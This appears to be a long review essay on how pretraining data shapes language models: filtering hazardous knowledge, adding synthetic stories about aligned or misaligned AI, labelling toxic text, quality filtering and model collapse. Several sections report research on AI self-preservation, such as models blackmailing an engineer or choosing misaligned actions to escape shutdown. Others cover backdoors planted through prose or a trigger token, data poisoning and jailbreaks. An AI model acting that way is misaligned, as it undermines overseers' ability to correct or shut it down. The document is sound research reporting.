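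The security firm Irregular's evaluation of the previous model, Kimi K3, supports the same conclusion. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 lagged behind the best closed models more in sustaining long operations and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge. Any training that makes an agent more reliable at long tasks should narrow that gap, even if the tasks are unrelated to security.

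Other explanations are possible. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that security material had ended up in the midtraining text and the reinforcement learning tasks, and that Moonshot removed it from both. If the much larger pretraining collection still contained such material, the model could have learned about security there. The filter may also have missed a lot.

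The test may understate the effect of filtering, since scores near the top have little room to differ. The filtered model failed 19% of the test and the unfiltered one failed 9.5%, so filtering doubled the failures. Without results on harder tasks, it is hard to tell whether counting successes or failures is the better guide to real attacks.

The score also describes only the model as released, because anyone can train open weights further. A model that has strong programming skills but lacks security knowledge may be easy to retrain on security writing, much of which is public. The evidence from biology and medicine suggests that filtering will work best for subjects made up of specific facts that few documents contain.

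### What legitimate users lose

In many fields, the same knowledge has both harmful and useful applications. Knowing how a virus spreads could help someone plan a terror attack or design a vaccine, so a model that cannot discuss it is less useful for both. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and benign material in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations, so neither keyword lists nor cruder ways of cutting out a subject can separate them.

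The experiments give only a rough idea of how much useful knowledge filtering removes. Shilov and colleagues put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' filter at 44%, which would mean that more than half of the documents it flags are false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to unrelated abilities, but the scientists most affected by filtering would need related ones. Chen and colleagues found that a filter set too aggressively mainly hurt chemistry and biology, though they could choose a setting that caused no significant drop on exam questions in those fields. But exam questions are very different from research, and a filter could remove much of what a virologist needs without changing a model's score on college biology.

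Security researchers face the same problem. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, so the filter presumably made K3.1 Pro worse at defence too.

*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a special marker before each one. This resembles inoculation prompting, and it keeps the knowledge available for legitimate science. Chen and colleagues criticize an older method of the same kind because the model still learns the harmful material, which a jailbreak might bring out. That objection seems decisive for open-weight models.

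A company that keeps its weights private can offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to approved researchers. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could add the missing text later without starting again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model with a database of the removed material, which would take advantage of the model's ability to use text supplied to it. Both arrangements require someone to decide which users to trust, and students and small laboratories may find it harder than large companies to prove they qualify.

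A broader objection is that filters work equally well on any subject. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, warns that a government or company could use filters to remove historical events or political views. If it filtered a public dataset, every developer who trained on that data would pass on the omissions, perhaps without knowing. This risk is a reason for developers to disclose what they filter out. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they filtered, how much, or how they checked the results. Some filters do not yet target dangerous knowledge. Those in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cover explicit content and personal data, and the report leaves detection of individual harms to future models.

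## Shaping a model's dispositions through the text it reads

Filtering medicine or virology out of the training data changes a model's knowledge. Developers also want to shape its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it could act in several ways. Knowledge and dispositions can vary independently. For example, a model may be able to explain how blackmail works and never attempt it, and a model that lacks any information about explosives may still try to help anyone who asks for a bomb.

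Developers mostly teach dispositions in post-training, but a base model has already learned how different characters tend to behave. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises one view, the persona selection model, in which a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them as the assistant. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it the assistant role.

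Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive or overpower their makers. A model that learns from this text how AI systems behave might behave the same way once a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant, a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. The hypothesis assumes that descriptions in training text can change a model's behavior, as happened when Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor by stating a rule in ordinary prose.

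### Four models with different reading about AI

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens and then midtrained on another 50 billion. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which described well-behaved AI for one model and badly behaved AI for the other.

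The team measured dispositions with 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The misaligned action always brings some advantage, such as more resources or escape from a shutdown. The team asked each question in eight formats and swapped the order of the actions.

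For 2,671 of the questions, the team generated synthetic documents about an AI in a similar situation, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The documents included news articles, research papers and film plots. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Matched questions | Held-out questions |
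|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned stories worked much better than filtering. These stories often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and then rejects it, so the model learned about both the temptation and a good response. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in these situations.

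The team then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. With instructions in the system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned stories. Post-training slightly raised the latter model's rate in several settings. Tice and colleagues attribute the increase to safety examples that covered toxic language and dangerous requests rather than deception or the pursuit of power.

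The stories can be added late in training. In one comparison, a model that read aligned stories throughout its training made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training. The rate was 15.2% for a model that read them only in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of them synthetic. That model trained on about a tenth as much synthetic text. The group behind the study has since moved away from full pretraining runs because, according to *Announcing Geodesic Research*, midtraining "can do the job".

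Average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the aligned stories ran throughout training, and to 47% when they came later. The drop was larger on two reasoning tests, where the model with stories throughout scored 11 points below the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one training run per model, so they don't know how much these scores would vary by chance.

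### Doubts about the two-option questions

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The 51% for the model trained on misaligned stories may therefore reflect random choice as much as a preference for misaligned actions, and the unfiltered model's 45% is also close to half.

Chance cannot explain the fall to 9%, but training on 2,800 documents per question comes close to teaching the answers. The rate also fell on the held-out questions, which rules out simple memorisation. However, the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the aligned stories may have taught the trained model something as narrow as picking the more responsible-sounding of two options.

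The evidence that stories about AI misbehaviour make models misbehave is weaker than the evidence that stories about good behaviour help. Adding stories about misbehaviour raised the rate of misbehaviour by only six points on the matched questions and not at all on the held-out ones. Filtering did lower the rate, but the filter also removed favourable and neutral discussion of AI, so the drop can't be attributed specifically to removing stories about misbehaviour.

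One result runs against the hypothesis. After post-training, the model trained with misaligned stories made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, with or without the system prompt.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a similar result when the documents were tried on a larger model, comparable to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, a second on the same amount of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

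On the two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In realistic conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third model. The model trained on misaligned documents did better on one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, while the model trained on aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario. The models showed no significant overall difference when they worked as agents.

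OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make failures of alignment more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour from later training. The third model had no extra training, so some of the shared gain could have come from additional text of any sort. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that the large effect on two-option questions carries over to an agent's actions.

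### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

An earlier experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), suggested one way bad text could help. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) had found that models trained without toxic text wrote less of it but were also worse at recognising it. Li, Chen and colleagues asked whether a model that understands toxicity better is also easier to correct.

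Their explanation is that a network has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions that stand for them in its internal activity overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose that a developer steers a model by subtracting c units of the toxicity direction v from its activity h. Along another concept's direction u, the activity changes from u · h to

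u · h − c(u · v)

Removing 10 units of toxicity also removes 9 units of the other concept if the overlap u · v is 0.9, but only 2 if the overlap is 0.2, which does less damage to the model's other abilities. In a network with twelve features and four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a rare feature became less entangled as they added examples of it.

They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity were about one percentage point more accurate on average at recognising toxic text when a model had trained on 4chan. A few parts of the network became especially good at recognising such text, which matters more for steering.

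The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for text that the models wrote in response to ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
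| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one before treatment and less toxic after every treatment, though ordinary fine-tuning made little difference. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the clean one and did less damage, with a loss on ordinary web text of 2.65 rather than 2.88. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23 and its perplexity from about 14 to 25. Adding 4chan text beyond 10% of the training data made steering less effective again.

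Li and colleagues also searched for adversarial prompts that would make the models comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, these prompts worked on 38.5% of requests to the 4chan model and 46% of requests to the clean one. With 200 requests, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The same mechanism might explain why misaligned stories helped in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The stories could have given the model a clearer concept of misaligned AI, which post-training could then suppress. Tice and colleagues mention this possibility, but neither they nor OpenAI measured entanglement.

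### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

A developer can keep the information in harmful text without training on the original wording. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones to add context. For instance, an image-gallery page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then articles that explain the moral reasons.

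The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this material. All the models looked safe after ordinary safety training, so the team fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals, and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
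| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing the harmful pages made the model slightly worse than leaving everything in, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' results. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never encountered harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. This need not conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' success in filtering biology text, because O'Brien's team tested whether a model knew dangerous facts, while Maini's team tested whether it went along with a request.

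The two teams that favour keeping some harmful content disagree about what form it should take. Maini and colleagues warn that unsafe patterns learned in pretraining are hard to remove, while Li and colleagues found that more raw toxic text made removal easier. Their tests differ, though. Li and colleagues measured toxicity straight after treating their models, without further fine-tuning, so their results don't show how long the improvement would last.

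Labelling marks harmful text but leaves it in the training data. In an early version, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in the training data and put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model learned to predict sentences given their markers, and the researchers put the "good" marker in the prompt when they used the model.

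In models with 124 million parameters, labelling cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also balanced low toxicity and general ability better than filtering did. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on up to 1.6 billion tokens of labelled text removed much less of the toxicity. Korbak and colleagues concluded that teaching a model good behaviour from the start works better than letting it learn bad behaviour and then trying to undo it.

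Maini and colleagues also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. When their model writes, a search program compares several continuations and discards the half after which the model assigns the tag the highest probability. Together with the rewritten data, the tag and search reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8%. When they introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

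The best time to introduce such material depends on how the developer will use the model. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models on safe text first, then added the rewritten, refusing and tagged material at different points. With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when this material was added after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With the search program, starting immediately was best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. Models that read only safe text were the least safe under ordinary generation. Models that started later also read less safety material overall, but Sam and colleagues point out that more of it did not consistently make models safer.

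Removal therefore seems best for dangerous facts, and rewriting seems best for teaching a model how to handle harmful subjects. Labelling suits a developer who controls how the model generates text, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the search program or ask for text with the "bad" marker. A newer form of labelling attaches misbehaviour to a marker that ordinary users would never type. In 2026, Edward James Young and collaborators midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that describe AI systems as misaligned when a new token switches on a special mode and aligned otherwise. They report that this controlled where misalignment spread.

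### Documents about an intended character

AI companies write documents that set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers can train a base model on text about such a document before showing it examples of the behaviour it describes. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie. The preference could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones, and the examples alone don't settle which.

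Researchers midtrained one model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by American values. They then fine-tuned both models on identical examples of those preferences. The first model came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions, so the documents determined how each model generalised from the same examples.

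The team also used a scenario in which an agent handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it and can do something harmful to prevent this. Midtraining and fine-tuning together cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, and neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. However, with enough fine-tuning examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without midtraining, so midtraining mainly reduced the number of examples needed in that case.

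Anthropic uses this kind of training in its products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models in a fictional scenario sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of conversations, so when a model worked as an agent, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

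Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has applied these methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it changed other parts of the training too, so the behaviour of those models doesn't show how much the documents contributed. *Announcing Geodesic Research* also criticises the report for lacking the detail needed to replicate the work.

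Differences in the reinforcement learning may explain why Anthropic's improvement lasted and OpenAI's did not. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's tasks rewarded only correct answers. Anthropic's documents also differed from OpenAI's in describing the particular character that the model would later play.

An independent test with Anthropic's constitution gave mixed results. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) reports midtraining a 120-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents about the constitution. The model blackmailed about 18 percentage points less often than a comparison model, and this advantage survived fine-tuning into an assistant and further fine-tuning on mathematics. Its general abilities did not suffer. But the model lost its initial advantage after fine-tuning in cases where a user pressed it to change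 its answer or two values conflicted. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the same content would have worked equally well in post-training.

Conflicting examples can largely undo the effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes and can either follow a charter of fair rules or maximise profit. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about following the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit cut that to 13%.

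Those 164 examples were only 2% of the fine-tuning data, but the other 98% were consistent with either motive, so they didn't counteract the 164. Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples also carried over weakly. The model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. In a different model, the documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

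Adding documents seems to work best when later training supports the same character or leaves the choice open. Asking a model about its values does not show whether the documents still guide its choices. After the 164 examples, the model could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, but it mostly chose profit.

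## What quality filtering does to general capabilities

Most of the text that developers discard is harmless material such as spam, page menus, garbled characters, and writing that a program has scored as unlikely to be useful. Quality filtering removes it so that a model learns more from each token. This has worked well in practice, but experiments published in 2026 suggest that filtering helps mainly when computing power is limited, and that a large model with enough training can do better on unfiltered text.

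### From web crawl to training set

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) built a filtered collection called DCLM-Baseline and measured what each step contributed. The researchers started with everything in Common Crawl from before 2023, 200 billion documents containing 240 trillion tokens, and kept 3.8 trillion of those tokens, about 1.6%.

Simple rules remove most of the discarded text. They drop pages that a small program scores as unlikely to be English, pages with too many repeated lines or phrases, and pages with fewer than two occurrences of common words such as "the" or "with". These rules come from an earlier collection called RefinedWeb. Deduplication then removes duplicate paragraphs and whole documents.

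The last step uses a classifier trained to distinguish a reference set of good text from ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues used fastText, a very simple program that classifies text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and half came from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. They then scored every remaining document with the classifier and kept the top 10%.

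To compare datasets fairly, the team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each and changed only the data. The table shows average scores on 22 tests, rescaled so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| C4, an older filtered collection | 34.2 |
| RefinedWeb (rules and deduplication) | 36.9 |
| Top 20% by classifier | 38.7 |
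| Top 15% by classifier | 39.8 |
| Top 10% by classifier | 41.0 |
| Top 10%, with Wikipedia as the reference set | 35.7 |

The choice of reference set mattered more than the strictness of the filter. When Wikipedia was the example of good writing, the classifier did slightly worse than the rules alone. In tests with smaller models, asking a language model whether each document was useful gave a score of 28.6, compared with 30.2 for the simpler fastText classifier. People's opinions of quality were also a poor guide to which text would help.

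The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for much longer, on 2.6 trillion tokens that were mostly DCLM-Baseline with added code and mathematics. It scored 64% on MMLU, the best result in 2024 for a model with public training data. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but was trained with 6.6 times as much computation. Li and colleagues lacked the computing resources to repeat most of their runs, so small differences between their filters may be due to chance.

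### What the classifier selects

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) suggests that stricter filtering can raise test scores without selecting web pages that are more like the classifier's reference set. The experiments used 350-million-parameter models, several reference sets and filters of varying strictness. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. If it had also made the training text more like the reference set, the models should have become better at predicting the reference set. With most reference sets, prediction improved under mild filtering and then got worse as filtering became stricter. Some of the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

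The reason lies in what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the document's probabilities under the reference set and the web. Suppose that one kind of page makes up 30% of the reference set and 30% of the web, and another makes up 5% of the reference set and 1% of the web. The first kind scores 0.5 and the second 0.83. A strict filter therefore keeps the second kind, although the first is far more typical of the reference set.

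The classifier in effect filters the reference set too, favouring the part that looks least like ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues found that, for most of their reference sets, this part was also the closest to the benchmarks. In one experiment, they filtered web text down to its best fifth and used it as a new reference set, large enough to train on without repeating data. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1%, while one trained on web text that a second classifier had selected to match it scored 53.8%.

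They conclude that such filters help mainly by removing bad text, not by finding a small amount of excellent text. Their comparison of separate score bands supports this. A model trained on a middle band could predict text from the top 5% better than a model trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middle bands are more varied. Classifiers also learn irrelevant cues. One reference set consisted of short documents, so its classifier learned to score short documents higher.

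Filtering data to raise benchmark scores can also weaken other abilities. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) selected web pages by their similarity to training questions from ten common benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these pages averaged 66.5 on those ten, compared with 64.8 for one trained on DCLM-Baseline. On other benchmarks, it did worse, averaging 44.2 to the DCLM-Baseline model's 46.3. Developers who adjust a filter until scores on the usual benchmarks rise are also selecting data to suit those benchmarks, though less directly.

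### Quality in the scaling law

The usual scaling law treats all tokens as equally good. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality term Q:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

In their experiments, Q is the share of undamaged documents, so clean data has a Q of 1. They damaged up to half the documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones, then trained small language models on 100 million to 10 billion tokens. For the language models, the fitted values were β ≈ 0.396 and γ ≈ 0.401. For translation models, whose damaged examples had half their tokens blanked out, the values were 0.250 and 0.173.

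Subramanyam and colleagues take a γ below 1 to mean that models tolerate damage well. But the amount of clean data that would give the same loss depends on both exponents:

D_eff = D × Q^(γ/β)

For language modelling, γ/β is almost exactly 1, so a collection in which half the documents are damaged is worth about half as much as a clean one of the same size. The model learned almost nothing from the damaged documents, but they did no lasting harm. For translation, the ratio is 0.69, so a half-damaged collection is worth about 62% as much as a clean one, and the damaged examples were still somewhat useful.

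This helps explain when filtering is worthwhile. If a developer can train on only a fixed number of tokens and has plenty of clean text, every damaged document takes the place of a useful one. If the developer has already used all the clean text, deleting the damaged documents saves computation but doesn't improve the model. The law is a rough guide, because the team used artificial damage and tested only one model size per task, so they could not check whether the effect of quality changes as models grow.

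### When the unfiltered pool wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filtering when text is scarce but computation is plentiful. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl containing 670 million to 10 billion tokens, often for many passes. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss that any combination of model size and training length could reach, with loss averaged over three collections of cleaner text. For the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

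| Filter | Share of pool kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Common-word rule | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition rule | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

With small models or short training, the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the pool than on any of the five filtered versions once they had trained long enough. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better on the pool than on the first four filtered versions. Results on three benchmarks were noisier but broadly similar.

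Fourteen million tokens is very little for a large model, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb version had. Training on the unfiltered pool still gave better results. It also produced better predictions of English text than training on the English-only version, even though most of the extra text was presumably in other languages.

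They then deliberately added two kinds of junk. The first was invented words made from random letters. This hurt small models, but the harm nearly disappeared as models grew. The second was additional web pages with their words in random order. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with these pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the real text eight to one. Even then, its loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, so a model can learn from "Paris of capital is France the" that Paris and France are related.

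Large models seem to cope by keeping different kinds of text apart, as in the example of the encyclopaedia and the forum with a banner. Mohri and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model that must learn several tasks with clearly distinguishable inputs. Its rank r limits how many independent patterns it can store. If the patterns have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, the lowest achievable error above the unavoidable noise is

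σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²_ρ

A model whose rank r is too small loses the weakest patterns, and junk can displace useful ones. Once r is at least ρ, the sum is zero and junk no longer displaces anything useful. The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for learning biographies also depended on model capacity.

Separation fails when the model has no way to tell good text from bad. At the very first token of a document, nothing yet shows whether the words are shuffled, and there the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage. False statements in ordinary prose are a more serious case. Let p be the probability that a model trained on everything gives to the right answer, and let a filter keep a share t of the relevant text with the right answer and f of the text with wrong ones. In a simplified model from the same paper, filtering lowers the loss by

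−log(p + (1 − p) × f/t)

The gain is positive only if the filter keeps right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If it keeps 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the gain is 0.29 when p is 0.5 but only 0.05 when p is 0.9. Quality filters select for style more than truth, so they may keep right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Mohri and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini check web pages that matched exam questions in four subjects, and it found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it. This was a brief check of subjects with distinctive vocabulary, and it does not cover deliberate poisoning. A few hundred planted documents could create a backdoor without noticeably changing the average loss.

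### Extrapolating to all of Common Crawl

The unfiltered text needed more passes to overtake the RefinedWeb version when the pool was larger. With 1-billion-parameter models, it did so after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three over the 2-billion-token pool and ten over the 10-billion-token pool. Larger models needed fewer passes, and with 80-million-parameter models the unfiltered text never overtook the RefinedWeb version on the largest pool.

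From these trends, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat training on RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for the largest pretraining runs, and ten times what one forecast expects by 2030. They got similar results by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and by assuming four passes over the pool, but the two assumptions imply very different models. Since computation is about 6 × parameters × tokens, the first implies roughly 17 trillion parameters and 40 passes, and the second implies about 170 trillion parameters.

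The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, so the figure is only a rough indication. The full crawl contains more duplicates than a small sample. The experiments used dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token, with no post-training.

### Repeating the filtered text

A developer who filters strictly may run out of text and have to repeat it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repetition costs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. They describe the diminishing value of repetition with the formula

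D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The fitted constant R* is about 15.

| Passes over the text | Worth this many passes of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition, because some models got worse when they were trained on the same data too many times. It still shows why a strict filter can be workable even if the remaining data has to be repeated. Training on 45 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-AI did for V4.1-Flash, would take about 12 passes over DCLM-Baseline. Those passes would be worth about 33 trillion fresh tokens according to the formula, although nobody fitted it to models of that size.

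In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) propose choosing how many times to repeat each document based on its quality. They found that documents with many duplicates in DCLM-Baseline tended to be better than average, so removing the duplicates also removes a sign of quality. When the token budget was tiny compared with the pool, using only the best documents, once each, worked best.

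Another option is to add a different kind of text, such as code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of training data, even when models were tested on ordinary language.

### Training on the output of other models

The web contains more and more text written by language models, and models trained on it may also lose variety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a process called model collapse, in which each model learns from its predecessor's output. Rare content disappears first, and eventually the models produce a narrow range of text that bears little resemblance to the original data.

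Sampling alone can cause this. An event with probability q has a (1 − q)^M chance of being missing from a sample of M examples. If the event is expected to appear once, so that q = 1/M, that chance is about 37%. If the event is missing, a model that copies its training data perfectly will never produce it, so no later generation can recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the process by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, having it write continuations, and fine-tuning the next model on those continuations. Performance got worse, and later models began to produce errors the original would never make. The damage was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles.

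In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that the worst results come from discarding old data. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. The loss kept rising when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly.

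They also prove the difference for a sequence of simple linear models. If each generation trains only on the last one's output, it adds an equal amount of error c, so the total after n generations is nc. If the data accumulates, generation i contributes only about c/i², and the total never exceeds

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.64c

When the synthetic data grows but contains no real text, the contributions shrink as c/i, but their total still rises without limit, roughly as log n.

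Keeping the real data prevents unlimited decline but not every loss. In the same team's experiments with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves for another simple model that mixing real and synthetic data does lasting harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. That result compares the mixture with an equal amount of purely real data, so synthetic examples replace some real ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead added synthetic examples to the real data and examined whether the error stayed bounded, so both results can hold. Another paper titled *Position*, published in 2025 on model collapse, points out that when data accumulates, the share of real text can fall towards zero while the error stays bounded.

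All of these experiments used model output without selecting it. Developers such as the Olmo 3 team select synthetic text and often base it on human documents, which should preserve more of the original variety. The pool that Li and colleagues filtered ends before 2023 and probably contains little AI-written text, so their filter's success and the better results from unfiltered text don't show how to treat a more recent crawl.

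### Choosing a filter for a budget and a pool

The best filter depends on how much text a developer has and how much computation is available to learn from it. Mizrahi and colleagues tried keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of a pool of 6.3 trillion tokens. When they scaled model size and training length together, the best share to keep, in per cent, followed

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations used in training. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 22% at 10²³. Taken literally, it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵, which the largest training runs already exceed. This does not contradict the much higher estimate of 10³⁰, because the makers of this pool had already cleaned and deduplicated it, whereas Mohri and colleagues asked when a developer could do without even basic rules.

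The evidence for a precise formula is weak. Nait Saada and colleagues ran similar tests with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect the formula depends too much on extrapolation. Mizrahi and colleagues themselves found that the best filter loosened much more slowly when they trained a model of fixed size for longer, as commercial developers do. They also assumed an unlimited supply of text at every level of strictness, which removes one of the main reasons to loosen a filter.

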